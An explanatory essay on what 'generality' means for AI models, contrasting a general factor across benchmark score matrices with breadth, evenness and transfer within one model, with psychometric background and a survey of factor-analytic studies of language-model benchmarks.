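# Generality across a population of AI models and generality within a single model

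## Two meanings of generality

In research on artificial intelligence, "generality" can describe a group of models or a single model. Generality across models means that models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Generality within a model means that one model can do many different things, and that what it learns on one kind of task helps it with another. Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Testers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. Because testers run dozens of models on the same benchmarks, they have plenty of evidence about the group, which is easily mistaken for evidence about each model.

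Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that "generality" should mean how wide a range of tasks a system handles and how reliably it handles them. Neither usage is wrong, but restating a result about correlations as a result about range makes it a different claim.

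### The score matrix

Both meanings are easiest to see in a score matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per task and a score in each cell. Here is a small invented one, in per cent correct:

| Model | Maths | Law | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 55 |

Comparing the columns tests for generality across models. Model A comes last and model D first in all three, and the only disagreement is that B beats C at law. C's row (60, 60, 50) is its profile, which shows what C can do on each task. The table doesn't show whether C carries learning from one task to another. Testing that would mean training C further on maths and then checking whether its law and puzzle scores had changed.

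Real score matrices have gaps. Krakauer's covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells hold a score, partly because many newer benchmarks did not exist when the older models came out.

A profile needs only one row, but a correlation needs several. If every row but C's were deleted, the correlation between maths and law would be undefined, not just small or uncertain, because no differences would remain to correlate. Borsboom and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, make the same point with height. Suppose that genetic differences account for 80% of the differences in height between people. If an epidemic left only one survivor, the heritability of height would be undefined. Even before the epidemic, it would have been wrong to say that 80% of that person's own height came from genes.

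### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together. At 1, the models' scores on the two tasks lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, models that score high on one task tend to score neither higher nor lower on the other. Below 0, models that do well on one task tend to do badly on the other.

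The calculation first standardises each column by subtracting the column's average from every score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. Model D's 80 in maths becomes 1.34, meaning 1.34 standard deviations above the average of these four models, and its 55 on the puzzles becomes 1.26. Multiplying each model's standardised scores on two tasks and averaging the products gives the correlation between those tasks. In the invented table it is 0.80 for maths and law, 0.99 for maths and puzzles, and 0.71 for law and puzzles. Standardising discards the column averages, so it removes the information about which tasks were hard for every model. D's 1.26 on the puzzles means only that D did well compared with A, B and C, and D still got nearly half the puzzles wrong.

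All three correlations are positive, so the table has a positive manifold, the pattern in which every pair of tasks correlates positively across the models or people in the sample. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. At a preparatory school, he collected rankings of the boys in classics, French, English, mathematics and musical talent, and tested how finely they could distinguish the pitch of two tones. All fifteen pairs of these six measures correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for tone discrimination and music. Tone discrimination correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music.

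Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", though he declined to discuss what this function was. He was inferring something that each boy has from a table of differences between boys, and the table alone does not justify that inference. He was more careful in a footnote, where he wrote that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually". He saw no contradiction, since a correlation is a measured tendency and allows exceptions.

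Later psychologists summarised the positive manifold with a general factor, which is a single dimension, computed from differences between people or models, that accounts for much of the correlation between their task scores. A common estimate of it is the first principal component, the weighted sum of standardised task scores that has the most variance across models. (Variance is the standard deviation squared. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.) For the invented table, the best weights are 0.61 for maths, 0.54 for law and 0.59 for puzzles. These give A a score of −2.28, B −0.40, C 0.40 and D 2.28. The four scores capture 89% of the variance in the three columns, but they omit details such as B's advantage over C at law.

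This arithmetic does not require a cause behind the scores. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity in a set of tests, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain why the tests correlate. Several theories accept psychometric g but deny that psychological g exists. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, proposed that each test draws on its own sample of many small, independent mental processes. Any two samples overlap enough to make the scores correlate.

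AI models show a positive manifold too. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend a good deal on which models are included, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The first principal component captures between about half and nine tenths of the variance, depending on the study. Generality across models is therefore well established, at least for samples that mix older and newer models.

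### Breadth, evenness and transfer

Generality within a model is less tidy, because the phrase covers several properties that can come apart.

Breadth means reaching an adequate level on a wide range of tasks. It is measured by setting a pass mark for each task and counting the passes, so the result depends on who chose the tasks and the marks. A model can be broad without any transfer between tasks. Suppose a developer buys training data for two hundred kinds of office work and trains a model on each until it passes. The model is then broad, but if practice on one task, such as invoices, never helped with another, such as contracts, adding the next task will cost as much as adding each earlier one did. Krakauer recounts a similar argument made by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, that enough training data can produce skill on a benchmark without implying any general capacity to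 reason.

Evenness means having similar levels across tasks on a stated common scale. Raw percentages can't serve as this scale, because 60% on a law exam and 50% on a set of puzzles may be equally impressive or very different, depending on the questions. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, instead use human performance, recording how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the human average on each task. By their definition, a system that is worse than people by the same margin at everything is perfectly smooth. With any reasonable pass mark, that system is even but not broad. An assistant that does every office task passably and writes software better than nearly any programmer is broad but very uneven. Morris and colleagues use "generality" to mean a baseline of ability above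 which a model's spikes rise, which is closer to breadth than to evenness.

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on a different task. It concerns a change, whereas breadth and evenness concern levels. The word "caused" implies a comparison with what would have happened without the training. A model can show transfer but little breadth or evenness. For example, training a small model on Spanish might improve its Portuguese but leave it very poor at arithmetic, law and every other task tested.

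People infer transfer from a general factor more often than they infer the other properties, but that inference is the weakest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. ("Claudiness" refers to a second, much smaller dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out.) In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and a developer has to work on each separately. Developers do all of this work because customers want all of the abilities, so the scores still rise together. Training on one task would help with the others only in the deep world, but benchmark scores look roughly the same in both, so a high correlation between benchmarks cannot by itself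 show which world this is.

Past AI systems include apparent examples of each. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text and then beat specialised programs at a series of language tasks.

### Covariation across occasions

Psychometricians, the psychologists who specialise in measuring mental abilities, have also studied single individuals, but they have mostly asked a different question: do one person's scores on different tasks rise and fall together from one occasion to the next? Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. If 100 people are tested once on two kinds of memory, their scores might correlate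 at 0.70 across people. If each person is then tested on 100 different days, a separate correlation can be computed for each person across the days. These 100 correlations need not resemble one another, and 0.70 need not fall within their range. In their own study of this kind, with 101 young adults and nine tasks, the general factor was much less prominent within persons than between them.

The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. Borsboom and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which coffee makes every drinker more neurotic, yet people who drink a lot of it are calmer on average than people who drink little. Both can be true because the first relation holds within each person over time and the second holds between people.

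For an AI model, the equivalent of a person's different days would be its different states: checkpoints (copies that developers save at intervals during training), settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers, or repeated runs of the same test. Covariation across states is separate from the other three properties. A model's scores could rise and fall together even if it were equally poor at everything. Covariation is also not the same as transfer, since maths and law scores may rise together from checkpoint to checkpoint only because the training data contained plenty of both.

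In a 2022 review, Birney and Beckmann argue that methods based on differences between people will give only a limited account of intelligence until psychologists add theories of what happens within a person. Their criticism applies fairly well to AI too. But existing psychometric findings about single people mostly concern covariation over time, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether a given model has broad abilities, performs evenly across tasks, or can transfer what it learns.

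### The jagged profile

A model has a jagged profile if it scores high on some tasks and low on others, on a common scale. People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with the average of a human group, and a model with the same peaks and dips as that group counts as smooth. They illustrate the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The people in the maths comparison were experts, so the gap would presumably be wider against ordinary adults. The next model in the line, Gemini 3 Pro, was less jagged on the same two tests, at 2.29 and 0.47.

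Jaggedness seems hard to reconcile with a strong general factor. If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, a model's maths score should be a good guide to its score on nearly anything else. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score was a very poor guide to its performance on visual puzzles.

The factor in AI models is too strong to be explained away by a few odd profiles. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found it to be stronger than the one psychologists usually find in people, though they declined to call it artificial general intelligence because their benchmarks were too similar. By that measure, AI models are more uniform in their abilities than people are, but by the measure of Morris and colleagues, they have strengths and weaknesses that no typical group of people shares. Both findings come from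 the same kind of system, since Krakauer's matrix, which has a dominant first component, includes models from the same Gemini family.

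## What a factor across models implies about one model

A strong general factor and a jagged profile can come from the same score matrix because they depend on different parts of the scores. Any score in the matrix is the sum of four parts:

score = grand mean + model effect + task effect + interaction

The grand mean is the average of all the cells. The model effect is the model's average minus the grand mean, and the task effect is the task's average minus the grand mean, so a task on which every model does badly has a large negative task effect. The interaction is how far the model's score on the task is above or below the sum of the other three parts. The split is just arithmetic, so it works for any complete table, whatever caused the scores.

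### A perfect factor with an uneven profile

Suppose that four invented models take four tasks and score as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 25.75 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 6 | 3 | 37.25 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 8 | 4 | 43 |
| Average | 75 | 55 | 5 | 2.5 | 34.375 |

Model 4's score of 90 on task A is 34.4 (the grand mean) plus 8.6 (its model effect) plus 40.6 (the task effect) plus 6.4 (the interaction). Its score of 4 on task D is 34.4 plus 8.6 minus 31.9 minus 7.1. If we square each effect and add up the squares over all sixteen cells, task effects make up about 94% of the variance, model effects 4% and interactions 2%.

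Standardising the columns, as in an ordinary factor analysis, turns each one into the same four numbers: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every correlation between columns is therefore exactly 1, and the first principal component captures 100% of the standardised variance, the most a general factor can capture. But the best model's original scores are 90, 70, 8 and 4, and standardising turns all four into 1.34.

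Standardising always removes the task effect. The model effects in any column add up to zero, and so do the interactions, so the column's average equals the grand mean plus the task effect. Subtracting that average leaves only the model effect and the interaction, which are then divided by the column's standard deviation. In this table, the division also removes the interactions, because they come only from differences in spread. For example, model 4 leads model 1 by 30 points on task A and by 3 on task D. If models had swapped places from one task to another, some interaction would have remained, and the correlations would have been below 1.

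The correlations between tasks stay the same if every model improves by the same amount on one task. If every model scored 80 points higher on task C, the best model's profile would change from 90, 70, 8 and 4 to 90, 70, 88 and 4, but the factor would be just as strong. Strengths and weaknesses that all the models share don't affect a factor analysis, although they account for most of the variation in model 4's scores across tasks.

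A low column average may mean that all the models share a weakness, or only that the questions are hard. The correlations would be the same either way, so an analyst needs human scores or some other common scale to tell the two apart, just as for evenness.

### When models swap places

Real models do change rank from task to task. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, are versions of Meta's Llama 3. OpenBuddy answered 64.97% of the questions correctly and Smaug 64.85%, a difference of seven questions. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects. Their model effects are almost equal,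 so nearly all the difference between them comes from the interaction between model and question.

Interactions between models and benchmarks can be large. In a comparison of models across languages, *DEPART* (2026) estimated the typical interaction at about 12 percentage points and the typical model effect at about 6.

An interaction need not reflect a special ability, though. Luo and colleagues also compared two versions of Mistral 7B, a small model, on a task of spotting humorous edits to names. One version got 109 of the 250 questions right and the other got 113. But when the correct answer was option A, one version was ahead by about 30 points, and when it was option C, the other was ahead by about 35. That looks more like a habit of picking certain letters than a difference in the ability to recognise humour. Such habits can affect rankings a good deal. Luo and colleagues estimated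 how much each model gained or lost from them, and removing that effect moved two models whose totals differed by 14 answers hundreds of places in opposite directions.

### Broad, even models with no factor

A group of models can also be general individually and show no general factor at all. Here are four more invented models:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
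| 6 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| 7 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| 8 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Each column averages 91, with a standard deviation of 1, so every standardised score is either −1 or 1. For tasks 1 and 2, the products of the standardised scores are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average zero, so the correlation is zero. The same is true of the other two pairs of tasks. The first principal component therefore captures a third of the variance, the lowest share possible with three tasks. Yet all four models are broad, since they would pass any mark up to 90 on every task, and even, since no model's scores differ by more than two points.

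In practice, gaps of two points would often be noise. But the data would look roughly like this if developers made every model excellent at everything. The correlations would then depend on the small differences that remained. Adding a fifth model that scored 20 on all three tasks would raise every correlation to 0.999 without changing the other four models.

Model effects make up a third of the variance in this table, compared with 4% in the table that had a perfect factor. Models' averages differ even when the tasks are unrelated. The averages of three uncorrelated columns with equal variance have a third of the variance of a single column. The size of the model effect therefore doesn't show whether there is a general factor.

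The opposite mismatch is a strong factor in a group of very narrow systems. Take thirty chess engines, programs that play chess and do nothing else, and test them on openings, middlegames and endgames. An engine that searches further ahead and judges positions better would probably do better in all three phases, so the correlations would be high and a single factor would dominate. None of the engines could translate a sentence. An analyst who added a translation test to show this would get a column of zeros, which has a standard deviation of zero. Standardising it would mean dividing by zero, so the analyst would have to drop the one test that exposed how narrow the engines are. (Measures based on how hard a task a single system can handle avoid this problem, because they do not need systems to differ.)

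### Two readings of a probability

Psychologists often go beyond computing a component and fit a measurement model, a set of equations that relate each test score to a latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as intelligence. *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* (Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla, 2017) sets out the simplest version, in which a person's score on a test equals the test's loading times the person's position on the latent variable, plus a remainder specific to that test. The loading measures how strongly scores on the test depend on the latent variable. The model also assumes local independence, meaning that the scores no longer correlate once the latent variable is held fixed.

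For questions with right and wrong answers, the equations give the probability of a correct answer. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, the statistician Georg Rasch multiplied one number for the person by one number for the question to get the odds of a correct answer. If the person's number is 2 and the question's is 3, the odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of a person effect and a question effect, with no interaction between them. Under this equation, a person who is more likely than someone else to get one question right is more likely to get every question right. Luo and colleagues started from this equation and subtracted a distance between each model and each question, which allows two models to be good at different things.

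Holland (1990) distinguished two ways to interpret a probability such as the 86%. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) explain them in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* with an imaginary brother and sister. John is two standard deviations below average in intelligence and has a probability of 0.70 of answering "2 + 2" correctly. Jane is one standard deviation above average, and her probability is 0.99.

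On the stochastic-subject reading, John's own response is random. If he could face the question afresh many times, he would get it right about 70% of the time. On the random-sampling reading, each person's response is fixed. Of all the people at John's level, 70% would always get the question right and 30% would always get it wrong, so 0.70 is the probability that a person drawn at random from that group knows the answer.

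Ordinary test data can't distinguish between these readings. Suppose 100 people at John's level answer the same question and a second one that is just as hard for them. If their answers are like independent coin tosses weighted at 0.70, about 70 people will get the first question right and about 49 will get both right. The expected numbers are the same if each person simply knows or doesn't know each answer, and knowing one is unrelated to knowing the other among people at this level. The measurement model fits equally well in both cases. Rasch took the stochastic-subject view, while *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, describes random sampling as probably the more widely accepted view.

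To apply a group result to one person, John, a psychologist has to assume that the measurement model has the same form within each person as it does between people. Borsboom and colleagues call this local homogeneity, and they cite a 1993 proof by Ellis and Van den Wollenberg that it does not follow from the other assumptions. They also consider it untestable. Asking John the same question a hundred times would not test it, because he would remember the question and psychologists cannot erase his memory between attempts.

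With language models, testers can get much closer to that experiment. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that a tester can put the same question to a fixed model in separate sessions, so that it can't draw on earlier attempts. The stochastic-subject reading would fit a model that got a question right in about 70 of 100 sessions, while the random-sampling reading would better fit one that always got some questions right and always got others wrong. The evidence so far is mixed. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in scores to differences between whole runs of the same test, but it leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, which would include chance differences in how a system answered a particular question.

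A hundred sessions with one model would show how consistent its answers are, and a tester could check whether its success rates match the probabilities that the measurement model gives for its level. The sessions would not show that its scores on different tasks depend on a single ability. They also would not replace a larger sample of models because, as Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated queries reduce noise but do not add independent respondents.

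### Einstein and the fallacy of division

Borsboom and colleagues argue that fitting a measurement model to differences between people does not test claims that treat intelligence as something at work inside one person. They open their paper with such a claim, that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence, which most people would accept.

The argument starts from the principle that a cause must vary along with its effect. In the usual measurement model, each person has one fixed position on the latent variable. Einstein's answers therefore cannot vary with his position, so his position cannot cause them. Saying that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent does not solve the problem, because the only lower positions in the data belong to other people. The claim amounts to saying that Einstein scored higher than someone like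 John because he is more intelligent than John. Imagining Einstein with the intelligence of a fruit fly likewise only compares humans with fruit flies.

Borsboom and colleagues therefore call it a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each of its parts, to infer that the latent variable exists within each individual. A jury, for example, can be evenly divided without any juror being undecided. They do accept a causal claim about groups, that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their expected scores.

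They compare intelligence with height, for which it is safe to infer from groups to individuals. Einstein could have reached a higher shelf by wearing platform shoes, and a taller man in his place could have reached it too. Height has the same effect on reach in both cases, and anyone can measure one man's height without knowing anyone else's. Intelligence might be like this too, but that would have to be shown. Correlations between people would not be enough, because Molenaar and colleagues found in simulations that a group can fit a model with one or two factors even when most of its members have some other structure.

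In another of their arguments, Einstein answers a test question. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, holds it in memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes down 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. The argument is less convincing on its own. Horsepower is a property of an engine, even though it doesn't appear in a list of what the engine's parts do. General intelligence might likewise be a summary of how well the processes in Einstein's head work.

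They reply that the summary would stand for different things in different people. John and his equally intelligent nephew Peter may both fail a puzzle, John because he has trouble remembering series of patterns and Peter because he has trouble imagining rotations. With a thermometer, the same physical process produces every reading. They do not rule out that intelligence could be a cause within a person, but they argue that even a thousand clean replications of the general factor between people would not show that it is one.

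The same argument applies to the first table above. Replacing model 1 with model 4 raises the score on every task, but the table doesn't show whether some change to model 1 would raise all of its own scores together, which is the Einstein question again. AI developers are better placed than psychologists to answer this, because they can change a model by training it and then test it again, which is at least something like giving Einstein platform shoes.

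### Does a latent cause have to act within individuals?

Some psychometricians avoid the problem by treating the factor as only a summary of the variance that the tests share. On that view, it can't explain the shared variance, because nothing causes itself. Van Bork and colleagues object that researchers usually want to explain the correlations. They argue for a causal interpretation when there is good independent reason to expect a common cause. Otherwise, they say, it is hard to justify focusing on what the tests share or assuming local independence.

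They agree that correlations cannot establish the common cause. Reading skill might improve a model's scores in both law and medicine, or studying law might improve its reading, which in turn improves its score in medicine. Both arrangements can produce exactly the same correlations. To tell them apart, someone would have to improve the model's reading directly and check whether its law score rises, which would happen only in the first case.

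The philosopher Naftali Weinberger raised a more direct objection to Borsboom and colleagues in *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause* (2015). He used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. For example, a low barometer reading predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. In Pearl's theory, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one subpopulation. Weinberger extended this to individuals. He argued that anyone who holds that differences in general intelligence cause differences in test scores must also hold that changing John's intelligence would change his scores as the measurement model predicts. If he is right, Borsboom and colleagues cannot accept the causal claim about groups and stay neutral about individuals.

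Borsboom's reply to Weinberger, *What is causal about individual differences* (2015), examines what it means to set someone's intelligence to a value. Weinberger had compared intelligence with smoking. John could be a smoker even if he were the last person on Earth, but his score on a general factor is a position relative to other people. A score of 1 means only that 84% of the population is below him. It could be lowered to 0 by changing John, for instance by shrinking his cerebral cortex, or by raising everyone else until the population's average matches his level. In the second case, his test scores relative to the new population would fall as the measurement model predicts, even though John himself had not changed.

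Borsboom argues that people make causal claims of this kind all the time. For example, Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. If he had finished second, he would not have won it, but he could have ridden exactly the same race and finished second to someone faster.

The reply shows that a causal claim about a factor need not be about what goes on inside a person. But Borsboom admits that he does not find the purely relative interpretation plausible or sensible, and he thinks most research on intelligence would make little sense under it. For example, people who look for genes for intelligence are not studying how a person's relative standing changes when everyone else becomes cleverer.

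A language model's position on a general factor is relative too. When developers release several stronger models, an older model's standing falls, but its abilities, which matter to someone judging how general it is, stay the same. Weinberger's argument doesn't help that person much either. It makes the causal claim more demanding by extending it to individuals, but supplies no evidence that the claim is true. The two philosophical positions differ on what it means to call a factor a cause, but neither gives a reason to think that correlations between models show what would happen if someone changed one of them.

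### What a factor does predict

A general factor supports predictions about other models from the same population. If a new model resembles the four in the first table and scores 85 on task A, it should score 65 on task B, 7 on task C and 3.5 on task D, because the correlations are perfect. The correlations place it between models 3 and 4, and the averages and standard deviations of the raw columns give the scores. But none of this predicts how training model 2 on task A would change its score on task C.

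With real correlations, the predictions are looser. Epoch AI's median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. If scores follow bell curves, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about three times in four. That is useful for choosing which models to test further, but a buyer who relied on it to pick a model for one particular job would still be wrong fairly often.

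Several benchmarks together predict a model's other scores better than one does. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a public matrix of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with many scores missing. Two dimensions describe most of the variation in the matrix, and the paper's method, BenchPress, uses this structure to predict the missing scores. Results from a small set of benchmarks recovered much of a model's profile, and the predicted scores preserved most of the meaningful rankings within each benchmark. This could save developers and testers a lot of money. The matrix covers mainstream tests of language and vision, so it is unclear whether the method would work for robotics or speech.

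These predictions depend on the new model belonging to the same population as the old ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that this is harder to judge for language models than for people, because nobody has clearly defined the population that the tested models are supposed to represent. Factor models also assume that the loadings are the same for every member of the population. If the sample mixes models of different kinds, a task might depend heavily on the general factor in one kind and hardly at all in another. Psychologists have methods for splitting a sample into such groups, but these methods need enough members of each group.

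BenchPress, for example, cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose profile does not closely resemble any other in the matrix. A model trained in an unusual way may well have such a profile, in which case its developers would have to run the benchmarks to find out what it can do.

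## Studies that compare many models on many benchmarks

Researchers who look for a general factor in AI models usually take scores from a public leaderboard rather than running the benchmarks themselves. On these leaderboards, some models appear many times under slightly different names, and most lack scores on some benchmarks. After cleaning the data, researchers still have to decide how many factors it supports. Published counts range from one to three, partly because researchers have handled these steps differently.

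### Preparing the score matrix

Near copies are common because anyone can download an open model, train it a little more and upload the result under a new name. The copies score almost alike on everything, so a popular model with a hundred copies would count a hundred times. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They used a clustering program to remove redundant models, then dropped those that had the same size as another model and a similar name, which left 591. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results, so leftover copies probably did not create the factor they found.

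Studies handle missing scores differently. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) kept only models that were missing scores on fewer than three tasks, and dropped several tasks that many models had not been tested on. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* calculated rank correlations for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common.

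For its component analysis, Epoch AI filled in the missing scores instead. It used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It first replaced each score p with its logit, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is more than six times as large as a rise from 50% to 59%, which makes sense if the last few questions on a benchmark are the hardest. It then estimated each missing score from the model's five nearest neighbours, the models with the most similar known scores. But this method assumes that models that are alike on some tests are alike on others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test.

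### Deciding how many factors to keep

The next step is to extract factors from the correlations between tests. After the first component, principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most remaining variance, and repeats this until there are as many components as tests. Factor analysis models only the variance that each test shares with other tests, and sets aside the rest, such as noise.

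Either way, the first factor will look important even if the data contain no real pattern, especially when the sample is small. In a table of random numbers with 29 rows and 27 columns, the largest component typically captures about 13% of the variance, compared with 4% under an equal split. With 591 rows and 12 columns, it captures about 11%, compared with 8%.

Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape as the real one and compares the size of each component in the real table with its size in the random ones. If the real first component is larger than the random first components, the analyst keeps it and moves on to the second, stopping at the first component small enough to have arisen by chance.

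The method is useful, but Ilić and Gignac cite research in which it picked the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. It is also more likely to miss a second factor when the first is very strong. The components share a fixed total of variance, so a dominant first component leaves less for the second, which is then compared with the second component from random tables that have no dominant component.

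### Three factors or one

In the earliest of these studies, Burnell and colleagues used the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and others of roughly that generation. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which finds the point where adding another factor stops improving the fit by much. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Language modelling here mostly means predicting the next piece of a text, without answering questions. The factors captured 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. The correlation was 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling.

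Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic", but the evidence for exactly three factors is fairly weak. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is acceptable. They attributed the low score to the small sample, and a second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

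The results from Burnell and colleagues could also have supported a single general factor. Their tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so a plain sum of the standardised scores captures more than half of the variance, and the first principal component must capture at least as much. They used a rotation, which redistributes the shared variance among several factors so that each lines up with its own group of tasks. No single factor dominates after rotation, but the overlap between tasks remains as correlations between the factors.

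Burnell and colleagues warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks in it. Their language-modelling factor, for example, could appear only because HELM included four tests of language modelling, which most later studies leave out.

Ilić and Gignac compared many more models on fewer tests. They grouped their 12 tests under four abilities from the psychology of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular subjects. The correlations between tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73. In people, the average is usually between 0.45 and 0.50.

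They planned to fit a model with four ability factors and a general factor above them, but it gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fitted poorly. They ended up with a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a second, narrower one. To get an acceptable fit, they also had to allow for extra similarity within three pairs of tests, such as European and American history. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The narrower factor covered the tests of reading and subject knowledge, and its loadings averaged 0.50, compared with 0.81 for the general factor.

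So the data do not support a model with only one factor. The tests may also partly explain why the general factor was so strong. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, so they shared a format. Many were very long, which reduces noise and so raises correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, still well above the human figure.

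Ilić and Gignac doubted that they had measured intelligence. Many psychologists reserve that word for solving new problems, and a model trained on much of the internet may have seen problems very like the ones in the test. They mention IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that Watson was built for *Jeopardy!* questions and would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. He proposed giving computers new intelligence tests that the computers' makers had never seen.

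Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" to leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. The correlations cannot distinguish between these, because a model trained on more exam-like material than another may do better on every exam, with much the same scores as if it were better at solving new problems.

### Larger and newer samples

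The same pattern appears in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics, programming, following instructions and using tools. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

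That figure comes from the loadings. With one factor and standardised scores, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. The highest loading was 0.943, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the factor accounts for 89% of the variance on that test. The lowest was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, where the factor accounts for 59%. The average over the ten tests is 75%.

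Epoch AI's component analysis used a wider range of tasks, including video, computer-aided design and games. The first component captured about half of the variance. All of its weights were positive and fairly similar, so the component is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores.

Parallel analysis gave only borderline support for the second component. It had large positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

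The negative weights mean that Claude models did worse on mathematics and vision than their overall level would suggest. They do not show that getting better at office work makes a model worse at mathematics, because the first component has only positive weights, and any second component at right angles to it must have some negative ones. The pattern could be a result of what Anthropic chose to work on, and Epoch AI notes that it matches the company's known priorities. Being recognisable gives some reason to take the pattern seriously despite its borderline size.

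### Why the shares are not comparable

These are percentages of different quantities, so comparing them does not show whether the general factor has grown or shrunk.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | What was extracted | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors after rotation | 33%, 31%, 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, with a separate group factor | 66% |
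| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | First principal component | About half |

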